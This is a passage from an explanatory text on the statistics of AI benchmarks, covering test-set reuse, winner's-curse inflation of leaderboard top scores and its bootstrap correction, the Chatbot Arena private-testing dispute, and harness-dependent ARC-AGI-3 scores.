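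Entrants in this contest also predicted measurements instead of the classes predicted in the Kaggle study's contests. Fregonara and colleagues cite a 2021 review by Liao and colleagues which suggests that overfitting may be worse for such tasks. One entry in a contest with so few images cannot show whether that is true in general.

### Why reuse does so little harm

Researchers have proposed several reasons why real overfitting is so far below the worst case. One is that models tend to be right and wrong about the same examples. Mania and colleagues found that pairs of ImageNet models were either both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, compared with 62% if the models had made their mistakes independently. All 66 models were right about 27.8% of the images, and all were wrong about 4.7%.

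The more two equally good models agree, the less their scores differ by chance. The difference is typically √(d/n) if they differ on a fraction d of n test cases. With 50,000 images, that is 0.28 points if they differ on 38% of cases and 0.17 points if they differ on 15%. Similarity between models therefore reduces how much a researcher can gain by selecting scores that are high by chance, but here only by a little over a third.

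Small reductions in luck can greatly increase the number of models that a test set can support. For models fixed in advance, the similarity of the ImageNet models raises the number that Mania and colleagues can guarantee about fourfold, from the 257,397 given earlier to roughly a million. The number rises to about 100 million if they also assume that some images are easy for every model and that mistakes on the rest are independent, though the real models do not quite fit that assumption. Models were even more similar in an automated search for CIFAR-10 networks, where pairs agreed on 97.5% of images.

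None of these figures directly covers researchers who react to scores. Mania and colleagues prove a better bound for that case, but it holds only if every model the researcher might have submitted, after any possible sequence of scores, resembles one in a limited set. That is hard to check because most of those models never existed. Entrants in the Kaggle contests used many different kinds of model and still overfitted little. Those models may have made similar mistakes anyway, but Roelofs and colleagues did not have the individual predictions needed to find out.

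Feldman and colleagues found that having many classes reduces overfitting, and this may have helped on ImageNet. It cannot be the main explanation elsewhere, because rankings also held up well on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, which have only ten classes each. The Kaggle study also included 40 contests scored by AUC, a measure normally used for yes-or-no labels. Public and private scores in those contests mostly agreed, though the study could not calculate margins of error for them.

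Kooklan's results fit Blum and Hardt's suggestion that researchers in effect follow the Ladder by reacting only to clear improvements. Of the 29 changes that moved the public score by at least 0.01, 23 moved the private score in the same direction, compared with 12 of the 21 changes that moved the public score by less than 0.003. An entrant who had ignored small differences would have avoided most of the useless corrections. Allouah and Duchi showed that ignoring small differences may protect less against overfitting on a leaderboard with several criteria.

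Mania and colleagues also mention Zrnic and Hardt, who proved better guarantees for researchers who cannot make full use of old scores. That assumption is plausible for people, who rarely keep and combine hundreds of results as wacky boosting does. It may be less true of automated search programs, which can store every score.

Recht and colleagues found little evidence for preferring one explanation to another, and several could be true at once. The size of the real improvements also matters, because researchers who can make large improvements have little to gain from fitting the test set's quirks. On ImageNet, accuracy rose by 26 points between AlexNet and the best model in the replication, while the margin of error on each score was about 0.4 points. By the end of the ultrasound contest, in contrast, Kooklan was choosing between changes smaller than the noise.

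### Reuse and language models

The statistical part of this evidence also applies to language models, because with any kind of model, a small test makes it easier for a choice to score well by luck. Many language-model tests are far too small by the 10,000-case standard that Roelofs and colleagues suggest. HumanEval, for example, has 164 problems.

The measurements are harder to apply to current large language models. The image replications tested classifiers trained on fixed, published collections of photographs. Fregonara and colleagues included language tasks, but their largest model had 142 million parameters, far fewer than current chatbots have, and they tried only 30 settings per run. None of these studies measured what happens when a developer spends months comparing many versions of a large language model on dozens of benchmarks.

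In a 2026 Kaggle contest, entrants fine-tuned a language model with 30 billion parameters to solve nine kinds of logic and arithmetic puzzle, and the organisers scored it on about 500 hidden problems. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (Patel, 2026) lists public and private scores for seven submissions. The one with the best public score, 85.6%, scored 83.2% on the private split. An entrant choosing by public score would have picked it over the submission with the best private score, which scored 84.4% on the public split and 86.0% on the private one.

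The first of these submissions scored 2.4 points lower on the private split than on the public one. Patel describes it as overfitted to the public split, but the fall is too small to establish that. With about 500 problems in total and a model that is right about 85% of the time, chance would typically produce a gap of at least 3.2 points between the splits, however the organisers divided the problems. Patel has better evidence of a specific risk of overfitting. During the contest, entrants discussed which operation a model should assume when a puzzle does not reveal it, and one choice raised the public score but lowered the private one.

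A replication like that of Recht and colleagues would also be harder to interpret if the model tested were a language model. If the model does worse on newly written questions, the new questions may be harder, developers may have tuned too closely to the old ones, or the old ones may have been in its training data. Randomly holding back part of a benchmark when it is first made would rule out a systematic difference in difficulty. To tell the other two causes apart, researchers would also need to know what the training data contained.

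## Why the top score tends to be too high

The highest score on a leaderboard will probably be too high even if the organiser scores every model only once, on a private test set that nobody has used before, and all the entrants are honest. No model can have overfitted to the test in this case, because nobody has had any feedback from it.

A model's test score is its true score plus some good or bad luck in which cases the test happened to include. For a model picked in advance, the luck averages to zero. But the model that comes first has probably had good luck, because good luck helps a model come first. The highest of several noisy scores therefore tends to exceed that model's true score, an effect called the winner's curse. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, trace the idea to a 1971 paper by Capen, Clapp and Campbell on auctions of oil leases. Each company bids according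 to its own estimate of the oil in the ground, so the winner is often one that overestimated it.

The effect can even make a useless method look good. Møllersen and Holsbø (2023), in *Inventing a coin-flip classifier*, imagine a contest to predict 20 tosses of a fair coin. Each entrant has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of getting at least 18 right. With 1,000 independent entrants, there is an 18% chance that at least one will. If that happens, the organiser could announce a method that predicts coin tosses with 90% accuracy.

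### The size of the excess

The excess is easiest to calculate for k equally good models:

- Each model has the same true score p. On n tasks its score is roughly p + SE × Z, where SE is the standard error, √(p(1−p)/n), and Z is a random draw from the standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1).
- Since p and SE are the same for every model, the one with the largest Z comes first.
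- The top score is therefore too high by SE × e(k) on average, where e(k) is the expected maximum of k standard normal draws.

The value of e(k) is 0.56 for two models, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand.

If ten models each have a true score of 78%, their scores on a test of 500 tasks will have a standard error of 1.85 points. If their errors are independent, the top score will be about 2.8 points too high on average. The winner will typically score nearly 81%, although all ten models would average 78% on new tasks.

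Real models share some of their luck, because an easy set of tasks raises every model's score. If the scores have a correlation of ρ, a fraction ρ of their variance is common to all the models. This common part averages out to zero and doesn't affect which model comes first, so only the remaining variance contributes to the excess, which falls to SE × √(1−ρ) × e(k). With a correlation of 0.5, the ten models' top score is about 2 points too high. That correlation is realistic. The ImageNet models that Mania and colleagues compared agreed on 85% of images, which at their average accuracy implies a correlation of about 0.6.

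An ordinary margin of error does not account for choosing the model with the top score. For a model picked in advance, the whole 95% interval lies above the true score about 2.5% of the time. For the highest-scoring of ten equally good models with independent errors, this happens about 22% of the time.

The gap between the top score and the model's true accuracy grows slowly with the number of models and shrinks faster as the test set gets larger. Møllersen and Holsbø calculated the expected top score for classifiers that all have a true accuracy of 90%. With 1,000 classifiers and 3,000 test cases, it was 91.7%. Cutting the number of classifiers to 100 lowered it to 91.4%, while instead raising the number of test cases to 10,000 lowered it to 91.0%.

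An inflated top score can also hide real progress. Suppose a new classifier with a true accuracy of 91.1% enters the contest with 3,000 test cases. It is better than all 1,000 existing classifiers, but it has only about a 10% chance of reaching their expected top score.

The top score is inflated less when models differ in true accuracy, because weak models have little chance of coming first. When Møllersen and Holsbø spread the classifiers' true accuracies between 87.5% and 90% and made their mistakes overlap, the expected top score fell to 91.0%.

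They also examined real Kaggle contests, and luck did not explain every win. In a contest on recognising cassava plant diseases, with about 15,000 test images, the winner scored 91.3% and the runner-up 90.4%. The winner's 95% interval contained no other team's score. In a contest on predicting obesity risk, with 13,840 test cases, the interval around the winning score of 91.2% contained the scores of 921 of the 3,558 teams. Møllersen and Holsbø estimate that the best team's true accuracy was about 90.5%, and roughly a quarter of the teams scored higher than that on the test. Even this estimate may be too high, since the same method gave 90.5% to 91.3% in simulations where the correct value was 90%.

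A company's published score tends to be too high for the same reason when the company tests many versions of its own model and publishes only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) analyses this practice.

### Correcting a real leaderboard

On a real leaderboard, nobody knows how good the models are or how far their luck overlaps, so the simple formula is not enough. Xu and colleagues estimate the excess from the models' results on each task. They treat the benchmark's own tasks as if they were the whole population and draw many smaller benchmarks from them. For a benchmark with 500 tasks, the method works as follows:

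1. Draw 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and keep every model's result on each one.
2. Rank the models on the drawn tasks.
3. Take the model that comes first and subtract its score on all 500 tasks from its score on the drawn tasks.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(268/500), because luck has a larger effect on 268 tasks than on 500.

Statisticians call this an m-out-of-N bootstrap. An ordinary bootstrap would draw 500 tasks each time, but it would give too much weight to the gaps in the observed scores, some of which are due to luck. Drawing fewer tasks makes the resampling noise larger relative to those gaps, so closely matched models swap ranks more often.

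The method assumes that the tasks are independent draws from one population and that the set of models is fixed, but the models' mistakes can overlap to any degree. To prove that the method removes most of the excess on large benchmarks, Xu and colleagues also assume that the models fall into groups with exactly equal true scores and clear gaps between the groups. The proof requires the resample to become a tiny share of the benchmark as the benchmark grows, but here the resample has 268 of the 500 tasks, which is more than half. Practical checks are therefore better evidence for the method than the proof is.

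Xu and colleagues' main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from 12 open-source projects. Each leaderboard entry combines a language model with a program that lets it edit and run code. On 27 February 2026, the leaderboard had 173 entries, with two tied for first place at 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimated an excess of 1.12 points for first place alone. Because of the tie, they averaged this with the smaller estimate for second place, which gave a correction of 0.90 points and a corrected score of 78.3%.

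This is less than in the ten-model example, partly because few entries were close enough to the top to win by luck. The first three won 86% of the resamples. The corrected score is still imprecise because it subtracts only the average excess, and these particular entries may have been luckier or less lucky than average. The ordinary margin of error on 500 tasks is also about ±3.6 points.

The record on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, or four tasks. Seven of the rises were smaller than the 0.9-point correction. Xu and colleagues advise developers to claim a new record only if their lead is larger than the estimated excess. This rule is rough because the previous record was probably inflated too. A paired comparison tests the lead more directly. If two entries get different results on 10% of the tasks, chance alone typically produces a gap of 1.4 points,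 which is larger than the median rise.

Xu and colleagues applied the method to 14 benchmarks, including all three parts of Tau2-Bench, which tests AI agents on customer-service tasks, and WildBench, which uses prompts like those of real users. The corrections ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded 1 point on seven of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
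| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 3.86 points |
| Tau2-Bench, airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 3.07 |
| Tau2-Bench, retail | 114 | 7 | 84.2% | 2.20 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 0.90 |
| Tau2-Bench, telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.3% | 0.18 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 0.09 |

The smallest tests needed the largest corrections, but the size of the correction also depends on the gap between the leader and its rivals. The retail and telecom tests have the same numbers of tasks and models, but the telecom leader was well ahead, coming first in 94% of resamples, so luck had little to do with its position.

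### Checking the correction

To check the method, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks in half at random, 200 times. They used one half to choose the top model and estimate its excess, then scored that model on the other half. On SWE-bench Verified, the chosen model scored 1.96 points lower on the second half on average. This is direct evidence of the winner's curse, with no formula involved. The average error across the 14 benchmarks was 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after it. (These figures are larger than the excess on the full benchmarks because each half has fewer tasks.)

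The correction worked less well on the smallest tests. On LiveBench's instruction-following tasks, it reduced the error only from 7.83 points to 3.22. On the airline tasks, it turned an excess of 4.35 points into a shortfall of 1.59.

In 100 simulated benchmarks modelled on SWE-bench Verified, where the true scores were known, the winner's score was too high by 1.41 points on average. The correction reduced this excess to 0.21 points, while an ordinary bootstrap reduced it to 0.46. The typical size of the error in a single benchmark fell much less, from 1.97 points to 1.55, because most of the remaining error was ordinary sampling error.

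The choice of 268 tasks is partly a matter of judgement. Drawing only 12 tasks at a time would have raised the estimated excess in the top score on SWE-bench Verified from 1.12 points to 1.91. Smaller resamples can hide real differences between models, and even the standard size can overcorrect when one model is clearly better. In a simulation with true scores of 50% and 60%, the winner's score was too high by less than 0.01 points, but the average correction was 0.18 points.

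### Rank intervals and tiers

Luck also affects how models rank. In another of Xu and colleagues' simulations, two models with true scores of 50% and 50.5% were tested on 500 tasks, and the worse one won 43% of the time.

The resamples used for the score correction also show how often each model takes each place. An 80% rank interval covers the middle 80% of a model's places across the resamples. On SWE-bench Verified, this interval runs from 1st to 6th for both leaders and from 1st to 7th for the third-placed entry.

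Xu and colleagues then group the models into tiers. They go down the leaderboard, adding models to a tier as long as all its intervals share at least one place. The leading tier on SWE-bench Verified has 13 entries, whose intervals all include 6th place. The leading tier has more than one model on 12 of the 14 benchmarks, and it has 19 on LiveBench's instruction-following test.

These numbers depend heavily on the method. With 99% intervals, the leading tier on SWE-bench Verified grows to 29 entries. If the calculation allows for correlation between results on tasks from the same software project, the tier shrinks to four, although the score correction for first place barely changes. A tier of 13 therefore means that the tasks do not clearly separate those entries under one set of choices, not that the entries are equally good.

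Bootstrap rank intervals can also be too narrow when models are tied. In simulations in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026), ordinary bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks of tied models only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for the paper's alternative method. That method compares every pair of models on the same cases and counts the significant differences. If two of ten models are significantly better than a given model and five are significantly worse, its rank is between 3rd and 5th. The tests have to be stricter than usual because there are so many of them.

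A rank interval also depends on what the analyst treats as a random sample. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, analysed 15 models on MMLU's 57 subjects, using 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. When they counted every answer as a separate observation, each model had a clear rank. When they treated the subjects as a sample of all possible subjects, the intervals overlapped, and any of three models could have been fourth. The wider intervals are more relevant to anyone planning to use a model on a new subject.

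### Better reporting and larger tests

Readers should ask for an interval around each score, ranks given as intervals or tiers, and a paired test for any claim that one model beats another. Some benchmarks already provide these. The leaderboard of *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a programming benchmark with 100 tasks, shows how far each score might move on a different set of tasks, and its analysis compares models with paired tests.

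Measures of uncertainty sometimes confirm the winner. *TraceDance* (2026) compares nine models on 107 small benchmarks built from records of AI agents at work. Claude Opus 4.8 came first in 99.9% of resamples, while the next four models shared places 2 to 5 and the last four shared places 6 to 9. On *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, one model was clearly best at summarising documents, but 16 were in the top tier for answering questions. A public office could choose among those 16 on other grounds, such as transparency or energy use. The true top tier may be smaller, because *MÖVE* groups models whose score intervals overlap, and a paired test can sometimes separate such models.

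An organiser can get an unbiased score for the winner by testing it once more on new cases. Having fewer finalists also reduces the bias. If the models are equally good, going from 100 finalists to ten cuts the expected excess in the top score by about 40%. Pavão calls the risk of picking a lucky winner from a large field "organizer overfitting" and suggests using the first phase of a contest to eliminate entries that do no better than the organiser's own example.

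Adding tasks reduces both the excess in the top score and the uncertainty about the models' ranking. Among closely matched models, the excess is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, as the standard error is. Xu and colleagues estimate that a benchmark with the same models and similar tasks to SWE-bench Verified would need about 630 tasks to bring the expected excess down to 1 point, 2,500 for half a point and 63,000 for a tenth of a point. More tasks of the same kind would not correct for faulty tasks or for models trained on the answers.

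## Private trials and selective reporting

Suppose a company tests 27 versions of a model, each with a true score of 78%, on the same 500 questions and publishes only the best result. That result will be about 81.7% on average if the versions' errors are independent. A rival that tests one equally good model will average 78%.

Xu and colleagues could estimate this kind of excess on public leaderboards because they had every entry's results. Someone reading a company's announcement has only one score. The right correction is zero if the company tested one version and 3.7 points if it tested 27, but the published score looks the same either way. The company can produce this excess just by withholding the other 26 results, without changing a model in response to a score as in adaptive overfitting.

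In practice the versions usually differ in quality, so part of the gain from choosing the best one is real. A reader would need all the versions' scores to tell how much. A 2025 dispute over Chatbot Arena, a widely followed public ranking of language models, was largely about this problem.

### How votes become scores

Chatbot Arena opened in May 2023, and its operators later renamed it LMArena and then Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names.

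The share of votes a model wins would be a poor basis for ranking, because a model that mostly met weak opponents would look too good. The operators instead use the Bradley–Terry model, a method from 1952 for rating competitors from paired contests. It gives each model i a positive strength π_i, and sets the probability that model i beats model j at

π_i / (π_i + π_j).

Suppose visitors compare models A and B 1,000 times and prefer A 640 times. The best-fitting strengths are in the ratio 16 to 9, since 16/(16 + 9) is 64%. Arena scores use a logarithmic scale, like chess ratings, and the gap between two models is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of their strengths. A therefore leads B by 400 × log₁₀(16/9), or 100 points. If B leads a third model, C, by the same margin, A is 200 points ahead of C and should be preferred to C 76% of the time, even if no visitor has compared them.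 With hundreds of models, a program searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable.

These scores have sampling error too. With 1,000 votes, the gap between A and B has a margin of error of about ±22 points. If a model has 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents whose own scores are well established, its score has a margin of about ±12 points.

### Meta's private models

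In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Shivalika Singh and colleagues analysed about 2 million Arena contests and 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. They started the study after noticing that the Arena showed visitors one of Cohere's models less often than it showed commercial rivals.

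The Arena lets developers test unreleased models under codenames. To identify the developers, the team collected 5,800 contests from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the codenamed models who had made them. The answers can be wrong, so the counts are approximate. The team attributed ten private models to Google and 27 to Meta, which tested all 27 in March, shortly before releasing Llama 4. The team also found another 16 from Meta on the Arena's separate leaderboard for questions about images, and none from academic laboratories.

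Singh and colleagues could not see the private models' scores, so they could not measure what Meta had gained. Instead, they estimated the possible gain with a simulation and by submitting real models. In the simulation, the best of 20 versions scored about 50 points more than a single version would on average. (A summary elsewhere in the paper gives 100 points for only ten versions, which is inconsistent with the simulation result.) Two identical submitted copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

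The 17-point gap between the identical copies must be due to chance. Each score had a margin of about ±21 points, so a gap of about 15 points would be typical. The 38-point gap between the two different versions is about 2.2 times its standard error, so voters probably did prefer one of them.

### Sampling and training data

Private tests also give developers data. A developer that runs its model on its own servers receives every prompt visitors send it. Developers whose models run on other companies' servers could request only 20% of the data. The Arena showed some models far more often than others. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of contests, compared with at most 3.3% for models from the start-up Reka. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models, which anyone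 can download, together received 29.7%.

Old prompts help a developer prepare for new votes because visitors often ask the same things. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To measure the benefit, the team trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, varying only the share of Arena data in the final stage of training. It then tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. Another language model, GPT-4o, compared each answer with one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

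| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU's college-level questions fell slightly. The Arena data therefore made the model better at answering Arena-like prompts, at least as scored by GPT-4o, without improving its general knowledge. The team trained only one model on each mixture, so the small differences on MMLU may be due to chance.

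### The operators' reply

The Decoder reports that the Arena's operators first defended private testing as a legitimate way to find the version users like best. They then answered the paper's main claims in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

Their objection to the simulation is largely right. They said that the researchers drew the scores in the original graph from a bell curve whose width they had chosen, so the claimed gain of 100 points reflected that choice and not the Arena. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, they added that the simulation did not separate real differences between versions from luck. In their own simulation, testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes each inflated the best score by about 11 points. That figure is plausible, since the formula for the best of k equally good models gives about 14.

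The paper now describes simulating individual votes and fitting the Bradley–Terry model to them, but the result still depends on how much the versions differ. For the best of 20 versions to gain 50 points, the versions' scores must have a standard deviation of about 27 points. With 3,000 votes per version, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 6 points. Luck would then account for about 3 of the 50 points, and the rest would come from picking a version that voters really preferred.

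The operators regard that as a benefit, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. The argument works if Arena voters want the same things as the people who will use the model. But luck can also affect the ranking. Two identical copies of a model scored 17 points apart, which was enough to put four other models between them.

They also say that this luck soon disappears, because the Arena keeps collecting votes after a model's release. If a model gets 3,000 more votes after its first 3,000, an 11-point excess falls to 5.5. But the excess is largest at launch, when companies announce their rankings.

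The operators point out that the confidence intervals for the identical copies overlap, so the scores give no evidence of a difference. Singh and colleagues already knew that the copies were the same, and argued that a developer could publish the higher score. With margins this wide, that would add about 6 points on average.

The operators denied favouring large companies. They said that any developer could test as many versions as the system had room for, and that they had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. However, a developer can use this option only if it knows about it, and Singh and colleagues suspect that only some did. The operators also decided how to share out the limited capacity, and outsiders could not check those decisions because they had no full list of private tests.

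The Arena's operators reject the paper's claim that private testing was an "unstated policy", because they had published their rules on 1 March 2024. Those rules, from LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the Arena, limited the public leaderboard to models that other people could use. But in their reply the operators promise that a future version will "explicitly state" that developers may test several versions of a model. Private testing was therefore public policy, but the operators had not clearly stated that developers could test many versions at once.

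Two of the disputed figures are less contentious than they look. The operators object to a claim that open models receive only 8.8% of the data, and put the share at 40.9%. The lower figure excludes open-weight models such as Llama, which the paper counts separately. The two categories add up to 38.6%, close to the operators' number. The operators also say, correctly, that the 112% gain from training on Arena data applies only to ArenaHard, which has fixed prompts and an AI judge. Nobody measured the gain in live votes. ArenaHard usually ranks models much as Arena voters do, but that agreement may not hold for models trained on Arena data.

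The operators confirm that they show the best models more often to improve visitors' experience. This affects the precision of a model's score more than the score itself, but it also gives the leading companies more data.

In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, the programmer Willison (2025) was disappointed by the operators' early statement that they publish a score only for the version a developer releases. A developer can still use private scores to choose which version to release. Willison wanted each top model to have a footnote giving the number of versions tested and all their scores. The operators' longer reply omits the scores of Meta's 27 private models, which would have shown how much Meta could gain by choosing among them.

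### The Llama 4 entry

Meta's main Llama 4 entry, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, reached second place in the Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, many users assumed this entry was the model Meta was releasing to the public. When they tried the public version, they noticed that it didn't write the expressive, emoji-filled answers that had appeared in the Arena.

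On 8 April 2025 the leaderboard's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They also released more than 2,000 of the entry's contests for public inspection and said they would add the public version of the model to the leaderboard (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Meta had put "Experimental" in the entry's name, but readers could not tell from this how it differed from the model they could download.

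More votes would not have corrected this error. The score may have accurately measured how much voters liked the experimental model, but it was no evidence about the public model. The operators' argument that fresh votes reduce the effect of luck applies only if the developer releases the same model it tested.

### The Arena after the dispute

The operators soon made most of the changes they had promised. In mid-2025, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* explicitly allowed all developers to test several versions before a release. LMArena also introduced a public list of retired models from 15 June and promised to publish all the votes behind the leaderboard from 1 July. The list addressed another complaint by Singh and colleagues, who had found that the Arena had almost stopped showing 205 models but had officially listed 47 as retired.

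Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) gives the dates of the later changes. Since July 2025, contests involving rarely shown models have carried more weight, which widened the margins of error and produced more ties. The new weighting makes up for unequal numbers of votes, but it cannot show how a retired model would have handled newer prompts. Since 18 September 2025, the site has marked every privately tested model's score as "preliminary" until the model has collected enough new votes after its release. The operators had originally promised this label only for developers that tested more than ten versions at once, and set the threshold at 2,000 new votes. The policy no longer specifies how many votes are needed.

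The Arena also has a rule to prevent a repeat of the Llama 4 case. It publishes a score shortly before a model's release only if the developer confirms in writing that the tested and released models are identical. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the site removes the model if the two turn out to differ or if the public version does not appear within two weeks.

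Visitors to Arena in 2026 still vote on pairs of unnamed models, and the site still uses the Bradley–Terry model, with adjustments for the style of the answers. Since May it has also counted votes from ordinary chats that it turns into contests. It found that these votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one the visitor had been talking to, so it corrects for both. Arena now gives each model a range of possible ranks as well as a single rank. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own. A separate leaderboard, opened in June, rates AI agents by signals such as how often users have to correct them.

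Arena still allows private testing. Its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* says that each unreleased model stays on the site until it has at least 1,000 votes or its developer withdraws it. The developer receives the results privately, and the policy does not require anyone to publish the number of versions tested or their scores, so readers still can't calculate the correction. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the company earns money by selling evaluations to AI developers, among others. This gives it a commercial reason to keep developers satisfied.

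### Choosing the test conditions

A developer can be just as selective with a single model by testing it under different conditions. If it tries ten prompts that work equally well and publishes the highest score, that score will tend to be too high, for the same reason that the best score from ten models does. The Arena's April 2026 policy let developers choose a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. A later version of the policy omits the sentence allowing this.

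The number of attempts matters even more. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model had solved 99.2% of the problems in a software reverse-engineering test "within four attempts", as Willison notes. The model's average success rate on a single attempt could be anywhere from 24.8% to 99.2%. If every problem were equally hard and the attempts were independent, it would be about 70%. The 99.2% figure is accurate, but a reader can't fairly compare it with a rival's score from one attempt.

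Companies also choose which benchmarks to show. If two companies have models that are equally good overall and test both on 20 benchmarks, each model will probably lead on about ten. Either company could then publish accurate scores for only the benchmarks where its own model wins.

### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The software around a model can change its score more than the choice of model does. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI grid puzzles, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The model's score depends on how many levels it completes and how few actions it needs compared with people.

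ARC Prize's standard setup gives every model the same simple interface. The model can keep notes from one action to the next, but the setup discards its private reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that this makes a model work out the game again at every move. The setup also deleted the oldest part of the game's history once it exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI tested its GPT-5.6 Sol model with two features from its own products, one that keeps the private reasoning and one that summarises old material instead of deleting it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

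According to The Decoder, ARC Prize responded that it leaves out company-specific features to compare models fairly. In September, however, ARC Prize began publishing results from both its standard setup and a "provider adapter", which uses the developer's own memory features.

| Model | Standard setup | With OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
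| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that it did so only with the adapter. Its standard score was 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

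The standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, because they all had the same interface. The adapted score is closer to what a customer would get from OpenAI's own products, and it may be the fairer comparison with people, who remember their reasoning from one move to the next. It would be a mistake to compare one model's adapted score with another's standard score. The Strands Agents team says Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its open-source toolkit for building AI agents, compared with 30.16% on the leaderboard. That is the team's own result, and the two scores may come from different games, but it suggests that other models would also gain a lot from better software.

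OpenAI looked into the setup because its model's score was surprisingly low. Developers have less reason to investigate a surprisingly high score, so faults that lower their models' scores are more likely to be found than faults that raise them. OpenAI already used these features in ChatGPT, so it did not have to search through many settings to find a flattering one.

Readers learned about the difference because an outside organisation, ARC Prize, published both results. OpenAI led its GPT-6 Astra announcement with the 99.9%, but ARC Prize released the 62.7% on the same day, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at all six settings for how much the model reasons, which ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard setup and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter. Each headline figure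 is the best of six, and the two come from different settings. At the highest setting, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, so choosing the best setting hardly affected the comparison.

### Registering trials and publishing results

One remedy is to make developers register each trial before they see its result. Readers would then know how many versions a company had tested. On the Arena, if 27 equally good versions each had 3,000 votes, readers could subtract about 13 points from the best score. If the versions differed in quality, the same correction would remove some real improvement, so readers would also need all the scores to compare the spread between versions with the variation expected from chance.

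Singh and colleagues therefore recommend that the Arena publish every private result permanently and limit each developer to, for example, three private versions at a time. If a developer tested three equally good versions instead of 27, its best score would overstate their ability by less than half as much. Neither change would be technically difficult, since the Arena already has the scores and knows which company submitted each model. Developers might test fewer unreleased models if rivals could see the failures, and visitors would lose some early access to new models.

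The Arena could remove the luck without revealing any private results by scoring a released model only on votes cast after the developer had chosen it. Choosing a model on validation data and reporting its score on a separate test set follows the same principle. The "preliminary" label is a step in that direction, although the policy doesn't say that the site discards the earlier votes. The Arena has excluded earlier votes at least once, when it recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards in July 2026 using only votes from 1 July onwards.

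An organiser can register only the trials it runs. Developers can test their models on public benchmarks as often as they like on their own computers, and nobody else can count the attempts. A third party that runs the final test under fixed conditions removes much of this freedom. ARC Prize's testing policy is to run each evaluation once, label the setup, and explain any reasoning setting it leaves out. Sponsors, which include AI companies, cannot delay or edit the results.

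Fixed rules still leave room for judgement. ARC Prize chooses which models to test, and its policy caps the cost of a run at $10,000, but every GPT-6 Astra run in its published table cost more than $17,000. It promises to publish an unreleased model's results within 30 days of the model's release, but sets no deadline for models that are never released. A developer could therefore have several versions tested and release only the best. ARC Prize tells developers not to use its tests in this way, but readers would need a list of all the models tested to check whether developers had complied.

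## Test questions and close practice in the training data

Developers of large language models gather their own training text instead of receiving it from a contest organiser. This text often amounts to trillions of words, much of it from the web. Benchmark creators post their test questions online so that other researchers can use them. People then copy the questions into code repositories, quote them in papers and discuss the answers on forums, and programs that collect web pages pick all of this up. The presence of test questions, answers or close copies of them in a model's training data is called contamination.

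Contamination can inflate a model's first score, so limits on repeated submissions don't prevent this. A private split helps only as long as its questions stay out of the training data.

### What a model may have seen

A model can meet the content of a test in several ways:

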